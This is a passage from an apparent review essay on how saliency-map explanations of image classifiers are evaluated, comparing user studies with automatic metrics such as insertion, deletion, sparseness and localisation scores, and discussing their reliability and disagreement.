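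*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) used photographs with at least two kinds of object and asked 200 people which one the model was focusing on. Recognising the objects was therefore not enough to answer. The task still assumes that evidence for a class lies on the object itself.

The way the map is drawn also affects these scores. *SketchXplain* (2026) showed people visualisations of faces for at most a sixth of a second and asked which of six expressions they conveyed. One version showed the photograph itself in the salient areas. The paper describes this version as easier to use than a plain saliency map but unfair, because it leaks information from the photograph. The paper also distinguishes the task from forward simulation, since participants identified the expression rather than predicting the AI's output.

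Kares and colleagues had a similar problem because they followed the usual presentation for each algorithm. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and guided backpropagation had no photograph behind it. Every group also saw the original images above the maps, but only the Grad-CAM group could mostly avoid having to match the two. Some of Grad-CAM's advantage in the user tasks may therefore come from how its maps were displayed. Because the groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction, Kares and colleagues suspect that the effect was small. This is weak evidence, since the same ratings also failed to reflect the differences in performance.

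### Judging outputs and estimating accuracy

Another common task is to decide whether an output is correct. The participant sees a photograph, the classifier's answer and a map, and accepts or rejects the answer. People can often do this from the photograph alone, and their score also depends on how readily they agree with an AI. In the following invented example, maps make people accept more of everything:

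| | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Score if the AI is right 90% of the time | Score if the AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| With maps | 95% | 75% | 88% | 60% |

The maps appear to help in the first test and harm in the second, although people behave identically in both. Reporting the two acceptance rates separately would avoid this problem. Müller cites several studies in which maps increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate, so the risk is real. In one experiment by Maehigashi and colleagues, maps that highlighted sensible areas led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or not, so a better-looking map can lower the score.

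Kares and colleagues showed participants three photographs of a class with saliency maps, but not the classifier's answers. Participants then judged which of six further photographs the classifier would get right. They were wrong 37 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The same participants also estimated the classifier's accuracy for the whole class, from 0 to 100 percent. The score is the distance between the estimate and the true value, which averaged 18 points with Grad-CAM, 20 with guided backpropagation and 21 with LIME. All three groups had maps, so these averages do not show whether any of the maps helped. A participant who ignores the maps and always answers "75 percent" will score well if the true accuracy is near 75 percent for most classes. A participant who ranks the classes correctly but always guesses 20 points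 too low will score worse, despite having understood more. Correlating each participant's estimates with the true values would distinguish these two participants.

These tasks also depend on what participants learn beforehand. Kares and colleagues told them that a classifier is probably working well if the map marks distinctive features of the animal, and that marks elsewhere could mean poor performance. The correct answer to a comprehension question about a map that highlights the background was that the classifier "is not performing well". The study excluded anyone who failed the comprehension questions twice, so everyone who remained had learned to judge classifiers by the plausibility of their maps. This rule can mislead, because a classifier that relies on snow will be highly accurate as long as the wolves stand in snow. It also makes the user task less independent of localisation metrics,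 which apply almost the same rule.

### Deciding together with the AI

In a joint decision, participants see the AI's answer and an explanation while they solve a problem, and the researcher scores their final answer. Any improvement may come from the AI's answer alone. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effects of the answer and the explanation by revealing them in stages. Participants first solved a visual puzzle on their own, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written rationale. They could revise their answer along the way, and they knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose when they saw the AI's answer and levelled off once the explanation appeared, while their confidence rose only with the explanation.

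The order of the stages makes a benefit from explanations somewhat harder to detect, since people had already used the AI's answer and had less room to improve. Their confidence still rose, so the explanations seem to have made people feel surer without making them more accurate.

Joint decisions also depend on how often the AI errs in the cases chosen for the study. According to Müller, maps helped people classify images only when the AI was right, but in tasks about the classifier, they helped mostly when the AI was wrong. One study found that maps helped doctors diagnose a disease that was present but also led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. A researcher could therefore make the same maps look useful or harmful by changing the mix of cases.

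Tests with experts are closer to real use, but they can leave considerable uncertainty. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts with another kind of explanation were right 75 percent of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7 percent of the time. This gain is larger than in the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, but a one-tailed test, which looks only for an improvement, gave a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

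### Rating satisfaction and trust

Kares and colleagues measured satisfaction with a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018). Hoffman and colleagues designed it to capture how well users think they understand the system. Participants rate eight statements, usually on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One original statement is "This explanation of how the [software, algorithm, tool] works has sufficient detail." Kares and colleagues adapted the wording to saliency maps, for example "the saliency maps are useful to evaluate the classifier."

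Besides satisfaction in the everyday sense, the statements cover whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is and when to trust it, as in the version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). Satisfaction scores will tend to correlate with trust scores partly because the two questionnaires cover similar things.

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers how essential each one was. They dropped the statement about irrelevant details because many respondents found it confusing. It was also the only one for which agreement meant dissatisfaction, so someone who tends to agree with any statement will look satisfied on the remaining eight.

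Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether their satisfaction scale distinguishes good explanations from deliberately bad ones, for example of how cruise control works. Only eight volunteers took part. The good explanations scored higher, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. Hoffman and colleagues call this a test of discriminant validity, but in Campbell and Fiske's sense, such a test would have to show that satisfaction can be distinguished from another trait, such as trust.

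Trust ratings are even harder to interpret. Kares and colleagues asked separately about trust in the maps and trust in the classifier, with statements such as "I would trust the saliency maps completely." High trust in a bad classifier is not evidence of a good map. Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations of the classifier that relied on snow succeeded because they lowered people's trust in it.

Participants' confidence is also an unreliable guide to their understanding, because it can rise without a real improvement or stay the same when there is one. In the study by Kares and colleagues, 96 percent of participants agreed, after reading the instructions and working through two examples, that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate classifiers with saliency maps, but they went on to misjudge more than a third of the photographs. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, participants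 were more accurate with maps than without them, but about equally confident.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* asked participants to rate each map after revealing which object was correct. Participants who had just answered wrongly had an obvious reason to give the map a low rating, so the ratings were not independent of the task results. Any correlation between the two may therefore come partly from this procedure. Asking for the rating before revealing the correct object would remove that influence, but participants would then have to rate the map without knowing whether it had misled them.

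### What researchers know about reliability

For questionnaires, researchers usually report internal consistency, which shows whether the statements agree with one another. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements with equal variances and an average correlation of *r* between them, it is

α = *k* *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for the satisfaction scale. With eight statements, this implies an average correlation of about 0.43, but they report 0.71, which would give an alpha of about 0.95. Either alpha would be good enough for most research. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), alpha was 0.75 for the same scale, 0.73 for trust and 0.68 for distrust.

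A high alpha means that the statements distinguish consistently between people, not necessarily between saliency algorithms. Suppose one participant likes technology and agrees with all eight statements, while another dislikes it and rejects them all. Alpha will be high even if every algorithm gets the same average rating. Halo effects raise alpha too. To measure algorithms or maps, a researcher needs to know whether different people rank them similarly.

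The formula for alpha also works for this purpose, with participants in place of statements. If any two people's ratings of the same 50 maps correlate at 0.20, for example, the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of 20 people's ratings has a reliability of 0.83. The average can therefore be reliable even when individuals agree little, if enough people rate the same maps. But averaging only removes differences that vary from person to person. If everyone prefers maps with the photograph behind them, a larger sample will make that preference look more reliable.

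Researchers can check the reliability of a performance task by testing whether people who do well on some images also do well on others. The figures published by Alqaraawi and colleagues allow a rough check. If all participants had been equally skilled and differed only by luck, their scores on 14 photographs of this difficulty would have had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The actual standard deviations were 11.0 points with maps and 10.8 without. The estimate treats photographs with the same kind of outcome as equally hard, which somewhat overstates the variation due to luck. Even so, there is little sign that the task distinguished participants who were good at predicting from those who were poor at it.

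The comparison between the two groups can still be informative, because much of the luck averages out over the 32 people in each. But the p-value of 0.045 accounts only for the choice of participants, so it does not show whether the result would hold for another 14 photographs, let alone for classes other than cats and horses.

Unreliable scores weaken the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If random error is the only problem, the observed correlation between two measures is their true correlation multiplied by √(*R*₁*R*₂), where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are their reliabilities. A user task with a reliability of 0.3 and a metric with a reliability of 0.5 would correlate at about 0.39 even if they measured the same trait. The reliabilities have to be calculated across the same objects as the correlation, so an alpha calculated across people can't be used to correct a correlation across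 algorithms.

Nobody seems to have counted how often user studies of saliency maps report any kind of reliability. Müller recorded 70 details of each study, including whether it tested its results statistically, but not whether it reported reliability. Only 53 percent of the studies reported statistical analyses of performance, so reliability figures are probably rarer. Reliability has been examined more thoroughly mainly for questionnaires. For instance, *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test* (2023) used a pilot study to revise its questions before checking their internal structure and consistency.

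### What between-subjects designs leave out

Kares and colleagues used a between-subjects design, in which each participant sees maps from only one algorithm. This prevents participants from guessing what the researchers are comparing, and from learning about the classifier from one algorithm's maps and using that knowledge with another's.

The disadvantage is that no participant has scores for more than one algorithm. A person in the Grad-CAM group has one average error and one satisfaction score, so the researcher can't correlate that person's scores across algorithms. The researcher can correlate error with satisfaction across the people in that group, but this shows whether more satisfied people perform better, perhaps because they are more interested in the subject, and not whether better maps are more satisfying.

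Comparisons across algorithms can use only the group averages. In the study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM had the smallest error in estimating accuracy and the highest satisfaction (3.98 out of 5), followed by guided backpropagation (3.91) and LIME (3.87). The correlation between error and satisfaction across the three algorithms is almost exactly −1, but this is weak evidence that performance and ratings agree, because none of the differences in satisfaction was statistically significant and their order could easily change in another sample.

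In a within-subjects design, each participant judges several algorithms. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) had people rank maps from seven algorithms for details in artworks, such as the Virgin Mary or a convex mirror. Each person's ranking can be correlated with a metric's ranking of the same maps, or with another person's ranking. But participants had first marked the relevant regions with a mouse, which must have encouraged them to prefer maps that matched their own marks. Seeing all the maps together can also make small differences seem important.

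For performance tasks, the researcher would need new images, and perhaps a new classifier, for each algorithm, because people could otherwise reuse what they had learned. Müller found that 22 percent of studies were purely between-subjects, 22 percent were purely within-subjects, and 48 percent mixed the two. Many existing data sets might therefore allow at least some correlations within people.

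### Performance or satisfaction

Many researchers argue that performance should count for more than ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared the two using written explanations. In the study, 189 people decided at what age hypothetical retirees should claim their US Social Security pensions. During ten practice scenarios, one group received useful explanations, another empty ones that added no information, and a third none. All three groups then solved ten more scenarios without help. People who had seen the useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had seen the empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied.

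The experiment shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether people have learned anything. It is less conclusive about how insensitive satisfaction ratings are to whether explanations are useful, because with 63 people per group it could have missed a modest difference. Compared with no explanations, the useful explanations led to significantly higher bonus payments for accuracy, but the reduction in average error was not significant (p = 0.07).

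Performance measures also have flaws. Müller found that even severely distorted maps usually did not make people perform worse. A task that gives the same result for good and distorted maps does not measure the quality of the maps, however objective the scoring is. Müller suspects that many tasks do not require the information that a map provides. Such a task would be no better than a questionnaire for checking a metric.

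Defenders of ratings can also reply that satisfaction matters for its own sake. People may stop using an explanation they find confusing or incomplete, even if it would have improved their decisions. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) treats satisfaction, users' mental models, trust and performance as separate things to measure. On this view, Shymanski and colleagues did not show that the satisfaction ratings were wrong, because people may have been satisfied with explanations that taught them nothing. The mistake would be to treat their ratings as evidence of understanding.

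This reply is convincing as long as researchers report satisfaction only as satisfaction. It also means that satisfaction needs its own row in the matrix and a second method of measurement. A study could let participants switch the maps off and record how often they keep them on. If participants rate the maps as satisfying on a questionnaire but turn them off as soon as they can, their ratings may reflect politeness.

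## Studies that applied metrics and user tests to the same maps

Few researchers have evaluated the same saliency maps with both metrics and user tests. Most of those who have done so report that the two disagree. However, they often compared a metric for one trait with a user measure for another, and some of the comparisons included as few as three algorithms.

### Three groups of users

Kares and colleagues used all three families of measures on the same maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. They used ResNet-50 as the classifier and drew 12 classes at random from the 1,000 in ImageNet. All participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one algorithm. In each of 12 rounds, participants estimated the classifier's accuracy for one class and judged six more photographs.

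Before collecting the data, Kares and colleagues registered the prediction that guided backpropagation would do best in both the ratings and the tasks, because human perception favours edges over surfaces. They later found the research on perception less clear than they had thought and replaced the prediction with open questions.

Users estimated the classifier's accuracy best with Grad-CAM. Its advantage over LIME has a confidence interval of 1.3 to 5.1 points, but the interval for its advantage over guided backpropagation starts at only 0.2 and ends at 4.2. The difference between guided backpropagation and LIME could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

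The ratings hardly differed. Average trust was 3.35 out of 5 with Grad-CAM, 3.34 with guided backpropagation and 3.41 with LIME, so the LIME group, which had the largest errors, trusted its maps slightly more than the others did. The confidence intervals allow for differences of up to about 0.4 points, so the study could have missed a small effect on trust, but probably not a large one.

### Ranking the algorithms by users and by metrics

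The averages below come from Kares and colleagues. The ranks in brackets (1 is best) and the rank correlations are calculated from those averages and do not appear in their paper. A positive correlation means the metric and the users agree.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME | Rank correlation with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' error in estimating accuracy | 18.1 (1) | 20.3 (2) | 21.3 (3) | |
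| Insertion | 0.9013 (1) | 0.8504 (3) | 0.8744 (2) | 0.5 |
| Deletion | 0.1273 (2) | 0.0687 (1) | 0.1277 (3) | 0.5 |
| Monotonicity | 0.7341 (2) | 0.8299 (1) | 0.4857 (3) | 0.5 |
| Sparseness, as published | 0.4283 (1) | 0.8081 (3) | 0.5564 (2) | 0.5 |
| Entropy | 10.49 (3) | 9.30 (1) | 10.11 (2) | −0.5 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.9102 (2) | 1.6733 (3) | 0.9012 (1) | −0.5 |
| Energy pointing game | 0.39 (3) | 0.44 (1) | 0.41 (2) | −0.5 |

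Insertion and deletion each correlate 0.5 with the users' ranking but −0.5 with each other, because each reverses a different pair of methods in that ranking. Insertion puts LIME ahead of guided backpropagation, and deletion puts guided backpropagation ahead of Grad-CAM.

None of these correlations supports a conclusion about metrics in general. Three algorithms can be ranked in only six ways. One matches the users' ranking and gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5, and one gives −1. A metric that ranked the algorithms at random would therefore have a correlation of at least 0.5 half the time.

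The signs of the correlations are also fragile. Grad-CAM beats LIME on deletion by 0.0004. If LIME had won by the same amount, deletion's correlation with the users would be −0.5. It would also be −0.5 if guided backpropagation and LIME swapped places in the users' ranking, which could easily happen with another sample. That swap would also make insertion agree perfectly with the users.

Grad-CAM's lead may also come partly from its display, since only its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph.

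### A score that the paper reads backwards

Kares and colleagues treat a low sparseness score as the mark of a concise map, which makes Grad-CAM the most concise of the three. They calculated the score with Quantus, an open-source toolbox of evaluation metrics, but its documentation defines sparseness as the Gini index of the map's absolute scores and lists higher values as better. The *Sparseness* page of Xplique, another toolbox, also lists higher values as better. Entropy has the opposite direction, so Xplique treats low entropy as better.

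Kares and colleagues interpreted the score in the wrong direction, unless they reversed it before publication without saying so. Their averages also suggest this, since guided backpropagation has the highest sparseness and the lowest entropy, while Grad-CAM has the lowest sparseness and the highest entropy. As published, the two metrics rank the algorithms in opposite orders. With the direction corrected, the rankings are identical, and they were nearly identical in the comparison by Stassin and colleagues.

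The correction changes the correlation between sparseness and the user test results from 0.5 to −0.5. Guided backpropagation then scores best on five of the seven metrics instead of four, and Grad-CAM scores best only on insertion. Across the three algorithms, the metrics and the user tests therefore disagree a little more than the paper reports.

### Which classes people judged well

Kares and colleagues also looked within each group. They asked whether people made smaller errors on the classes whose maps scored better. For each metric and each algorithm, they fitted a regression that gives every participant a separate baseline, 21 regressions in all. The coefficients show how many points the error changes when the metric rises by one, and an asterisk marks those that the paper reports as significant:

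| Metric | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME | Sign if better maps mean smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | −6.9 | 0.5 | 9.5* | − |
| Deletion | 2.4 | 43.4* | 24.3* | + |
| Monotonicity | −5.5 | 32.4* | −0.9 | − |
| Sparseness | 14.0 | −46.3* | −13.3* | − (the paper expects +) |
| Entropy | −15.3* | 9.0* | −1.4 | + |
| Average sensitivity | −305.6* | −1.6 | −95.0* | + |
| Energy pointing game | −13.8* | −17.8* | −5.4 | − |

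For guided backpropagation, for example, a deletion score that is worse by 0.1 goes with an error about 4 points larger.

In the paper's reading, seven of the twelve significant coefficients have the wrong sign, which is why Kares and colleagues call many of the relationships counterintuitive. Two of the seven concern sparseness and have the expected sign after the correction, leaving seven results in the expected direction and five against it. The correction also removes a contradiction for guided backpropagation. In the published reading, more concise maps went with smaller errors when conciseness was measured by entropy, but with larger errors when it was measured by sparseness. After the correction, they go with smaller errors on both metrics. For Grad-CAM, more concise maps go with larger errors on both metrics, although only the entropy result is significant.

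The result for average sensitivity remains puzzling. Less robust maps were associated with smaller errors. Kares and colleagues suggest that sensitive maps let people see how a map reacts to tiny changes, but participants never saw maps of slightly altered copies of a photograph, so they could not have noticed this. Some other feature of the classes probably explains the result.

The energy pointing game's correlation has the expected sign for all three algorithms and is significant for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, even though its correlation across the algorithms is −0.5. The instructions may explain much of its success, because Kares and colleagues had taught participants to treat marks on an animal's distinctive features as a good sign. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so participants who saw the map highlight the animal and guessed a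 high accuracy were usually close, while those who saw it highlight the background and guessed a low accuracy would often have been wrong.

The significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence. Everyone in a group saw the same maps, so each regression has only 12 different values of the metric, one per class. Yet it treats more than 600 answers as separate evidence about that metric. It includes a baseline for each participant but not for each class, so anything that makes a class hard for everybody can look like an effect of the metric. For instance, if the classifier rarely recognises a class, everyone who assumes that the classifier usually succeeds will make large errors on that class.

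Without a baseline for each class, the model could produce many false results. Suppose that roughly a tenth of the variation in errors comes from the class and that 55 people judged each class. The real uncertainty of a coefficient is then √(1 + 54 × 0.1), or about 2.5, times the model's estimate. About 44 percent of metrics with no relation to user error would pass the 5 percent threshold, so 21 tests of such metrics would give about nine false results. Kares and colleagues found twelve significant results. Even a share smaller than the assumed tenth would produce several false results. A baseline for each class would have prevented this, but most of the significant results would probably have disappeared.

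Comparing within groups has one advantage over comparing between algorithms, because everyone in a group saw maps in the same display. The photograph behind Grad-CAM's maps therefore cannot explain these results.

### Learning to predict the classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) come closer to comparing a metric and a user task for the same trait. They recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept about 240 for each of three experiments after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's outputs and saliency maps, then predicted its outputs for seven new photographs without maps.

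Hiding the maps during the test prevents the problem in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, where punctuation reveals the classifier's errors. Participants have to learn a rule from the earlier maps and apply it to photographs shown without maps, so a map that merely encodes the classifier's output cannot help them.

Colin and colleagues tested six algorithms with about 30 people each. A baseline group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas that a program had computed without the classifier. The Utility score divides the accuracy of a group by that of the baseline group, so 1 means no benefit:

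| Maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The first classifier relied on the background, as in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues. People predicted about 82 percent of its outputs with Grad-CAM, compared with 62 percent without maps. The second classifier told two plant families apart by their leaves. The third had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes and often confused them. No algorithm helped people predict its outputs.

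The ranking of the six algorithms in the user task changed from one experiment to the next. The rank correlation, calculated from the table, is −0.13 between the husky and leaf experiments and −0.90 between the husky and fox experiments. The differences in the fox experiment were not significant, so the near-perfect reversal may be due to chance. Still, a metric that gave the same ranking every time could not have matched the user results in all three experiments.

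Some of this disagreement is probably real. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps, such as those from Grad-CAM and occlusion, suit a classifier that relies on a large area of snow. Plain gradients produce fine, scattered maps, which look noisy over a large area but can pick out the veins and edges of a leaf. Plain gradients came joint last on the husky images and joint first on the leaf images.

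Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness as one minus the deletion score, so that higher is better. They found a weak and possibly negative relation with Utility. In the husky and leaf experiments, the algorithms that helped people least were among the best on deletion. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the correlation in these two experiments as negative. Colin and colleagues also considered insertion and faithfulness correlation, and concluded that no faithfulness metric predicted when maps would be useful.

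With six algorithms, a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant. The negative trend therefore does not establish that faithful maps are less useful, and the experiments cannot rule out a moderate positive relation. Colin and colleagues also designed their utility measure to reward maps that are both faithful and easy to understand, so a faithful map that nobody can read should get a low score.

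They tested this second part by measuring each map's complexity as the size of its JPEG-compressed file. Simpler maps were clearly more useful in the husky experiment, but the leaf experiment was inconclusive. A smooth blob should compress to a small file, whereas entropy ignores where the marked pixels lie. This may be why the simplest maps helped people most with the huskies, while in the study by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped users most but was the least concise algorithm by entropy.

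The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Colin and colleagues measured this similarity with a score that approximates human judgments, and it correlated more strongly with the maps' usefulness than faithfulness or complexity did. Every algorithm had a high similarity score on the foxes. But the 18 combinations of algorithm and experiment come from only three classification problems, so the correlation may mostly reflect that one of the problems was harder.

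### Accepting or rejecting the classifier's answer

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 lay users decided whether a classifier's answer was right. Everyone saw the photograph, the answer and the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the predicted class. Another group saw maps from a salient-object detector, which marks the most noticeable object and has no access to the classifier.

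| Users saw | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |

Users did about as well with the object detector's maps as with Grad-CAM's, although the detector's maps contain no information about the classifier. The task can therefore hardly show which maps are more faithful. The classifier had got two thirds of the photographs wrong, so a person who rejected every one of its answers would have scored about 67 percent, more than any group scored on the dogs.

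Nguyen and colleagues compared users' accuracy with three localisation scores, each based on a hand-drawn box around the object. The first was the pointing game. The second was intersection over union, the area shared by the marked region and the box divided by the total area they cover. The third depended on whether a box around the marked region had an intersection over union above one half with the hand-drawn box.

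They calculated the correlations over 150 photographs from each dataset, separately for the two saliency algorithms. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively. In the other three combinations of algorithm and dataset, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

These values may be low partly because the user scores are unreliable. Only about two people judged each photograph with a given kind of map. If two people's answers about the same photographs correlate at 0.20, the average of two answers has a reliability of 0.33. Correcting for this unreliability would raise an observed correlation of 0.22 to about 0.38, but correlations close to zero would stay close to zero.

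The classifier was right about all 150 photographs in each set, so the users' "accuracy" is the share of people who accepted its answer. If people accept any answer when the map neatly covers the object, the metric will appear to predict good decisions. Including photographs that the classifier got wrong would have exposed this, but a localisation score makes little sense for them, because the hand-drawn boxes mark the true class and not the one the classifier named.

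Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran *HIVE*, a set of user tests for visual explanations, with 950 people in 19 studies of 50 each. They tried to keep participants from relying on what they already knew by hiding the class names in most of the studies and by using photographs of bird species, which most people cannot tell apart, alongside ImageNet photographs.

In the agreement task, people saw one output with its explanation and said how confident they were that the output was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72 percent of the correct outputs and 67 percent of the incorrect ones. In the distinction task, they saw four possible outputs, each with its own map, and tried to pick the correct one. They succeeded 71 percent of the time when the classifier was right and 26 percent of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

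Kim and colleagues also asked people to pick the output that the classifier had chosen, whether or not it was correct. When the classifier misidentified a bird, people picked its output 54 percent of the time. They were much better at using Grad-CAM maps to identify the classifier's choice than to identify the bird. This task is the part of HIVE that comes closest to testing faithfulness.

The metrics that Kim and colleagues used, however, were again localisation scores: the pointing game, its energy version and intersection over union. These scores had almost no correlation with people's confidence in the agreement task and no meaningful relation to their choices in the distinction task. Both findings compare plausibility with something else, so a low correlation is not evidence against either the metrics or the user tests. Kim and colleagues suspect that localisation can mislead people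 in the distinction task. When they revealed the true class of ImageNet photographs, accuracy fell slightly, from 51 to 49 percent with Grad-CAM, perhaps because people then chose the map that best covered the named object.

*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a pilot study with 33 participants, adapts both HIVE tasks so that each participant sees explanations from four systems, including Grad-CAM. This design allows correlations within each person, which the between-subjects studies do not. But each person's scores would be very coarse, because there are only three trials per system and task.

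### Showing the same fragments to people and a network

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave people and a classifier the same task. They blacked out 95 percent of each photograph, leaving only the part that an algorithm had marked as most important. The algorithms were Grad-CAM and XRAI, which divides the photograph into regions and scores each region as a whole. For comparison, Müller and colleagues also made fragments from areas that people had looked at and from areas that people had outlined with a mouse.

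In the more demanding of two experiments, 24 people read a label such as "lighthouse" and decided whether the fragment matched it. Wrong labels always named a similar category, such as "windmill". Right after the task, 32 people from the two experiments rated how well each fragment depicted its category. The network, a ResNet-152, classified the same fragments. Its top-5 accuracy is the share of fragments whose correct category was among its five highest-ranked predictions.

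| | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's errors, Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% |
| People's errors, XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% |
| Rating out of 10, Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Rating out of 10, XRAI | 8.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Network's top-5 accuracy, Grad-CAM | 30% | 0% | 15% |
| Network's top-5 accuracy, XRAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |

People made fewer errors with XRAI for objects and with Grad-CAM for indoor scenes, and they also rated those methods higher. For landscapes, they rated Grad-CAM clearly higher, but its advantage in errors was not significant.

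Müller and colleagues conclude that the results for people and the network largely agreed about the two algorithms, but the evidence for this is weak. Each percentage for the network comes from 20 photographs, so its better result with Grad-CAM for landscapes means that it recognised three fragments, compared with none for XRAI. It recognised no indoor scenes from fragments of this size. When Müller and colleagues enlarged the fragments, the network did better with XRAI for indoor scenes, whereas people had done better with Grad-CAM on the small ones.

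The study is still useful for a multitrait-multimethod matrix because it measures one trait, plausibility, in two ways. One is a task of recognising a category from the marked region, and the other is a rating of how well the region depicts that category. The paper gives averages for 12 combinations of fragment and photograph type, and combinations with fewer recognition errors tend to have higher ratings (rank correlation 0.83). The network's confidence in the right category, which resembles a single step of the insertion metric, measures faithfulness. Its rank correlation is 0.18 with the recognition task and 0.49 with the ratings.

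The highest correlation is between two measures of the same trait, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske hoped for. But the 0.83 is probably too high, because the ratings came from people who had just done the recognition task with the same fragments. The network's scores for indoor scenes were all close to zero, which makes their order almost meaningless and may have lowered the other two correlations. Half of the 12 combinations use fragments from people instead of saliency algorithms.

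The fragments that people outlined raise a question about whether the network's score measures faithfulness. For objects, the network's top-5 accuracy was 80 percent with these fragments, well above its accuracy with those from either algorithm. The people knew nothing about the network, but they may have identified the region it relies on better than the algorithms did. Alternatively, the score may simply reward compact regions that contain the whole object.

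### Where the results conflict

The studies filled different parts of the matrix:

| Study | Objects of measurement | Metric | User measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kares and colleagues | 3 algorithms | Faithfulness, conciseness, robustness, plausibility | Usefulness (estimating accuracy) | Rank correlations of 0.5 or −0.5 |
| Kares and colleagues | 12 classes per algorithm | The same four traits | Usefulness (estimating accuracy) | Plausibility and deletion as expected, others mixed |
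| Colin and colleagues | 6 algorithms in each of 3 experiments | Faithfulness | Faithfulness and ease of understanding (predicting outputs) | Weak, possibly negative |
| Colin and colleagues | 6 algorithms in each of 3 experiments | Conciseness (file size) | Faithfulness and ease of understanding (predicting outputs) | Strong for huskies, unclear for leaves |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 150 photographs per dataset | Plausibility | Acceptance of correct answers | −0.12 to 0.22 |
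| Kim and colleagues | Single maps | Plausibility | Confidence in an output | Near zero |
| Müller and colleagues | 12 combinations of fragment and photograph type | Faithfulness (the network's confidence) | Plausibility (recognition task) | 0.18 |

Two further studies reported that metrics and user tests did not agree. The title of a 2021 workshop paper by Biessmann and Refiano, cited by Colin and colleagues, says that metrics with and without humans in the loop "are not correlated". Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people classified fragments from four saliency algorithms. People did better with connected regions than with scattered pixels, and their results did not match those of the faithfulness metrics.

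The studies conflict most clearly on localisation, which predicted smaller errors for two of the algorithms in the study by Kares and colleagues but almost nothing in the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference. Kares and colleagues taught people to judge a classifier by whether its maps highlight the animal, while users in the study by Nguyen and colleagues could often check the answer by looking at the photograph. The analysis may also contribute, because the studies that found almost no relationship used single maps, while the positive results rest on 12 classes and a statistical model that inflates their significance.

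The results for deletion also conflict. For guided backpropagation and LIME, classes with better scores had smaller errors, but in two of the experiments by Colin and colleagues, the algorithms with the best scores helped people least. Both results could be true because the first compares classes and the second compares algorithms. The husky and leaf experiments also used different classifiers and a different user task, so the studies can't show which of these differences matters.

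Even the user results for Grad-CAM vary from study to study. It helped people most on the husky images and in the study by Kares and colleagues, made almost no difference in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, and had the lowest Utility score of the six algorithms on the fox images.

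## Matrices already built for other explanations and for AI benchmarks

Several searches found no full multitrait-multimethod matrix for saliency maps, although one may exist. Researchers have built matrices for other explanations, generated text and simulated users, and have adapted the approach to AI benchmarks. Only one of the main examples compares people with an automatic measure on the same set of traits.

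### Concepts inside a language model

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues studied explanations that describe a language model through concepts. A concept is a pattern in the numbers that one layer of the model computes for each word. One of their concepts is most active on words such as "north", "west" and "eastern".

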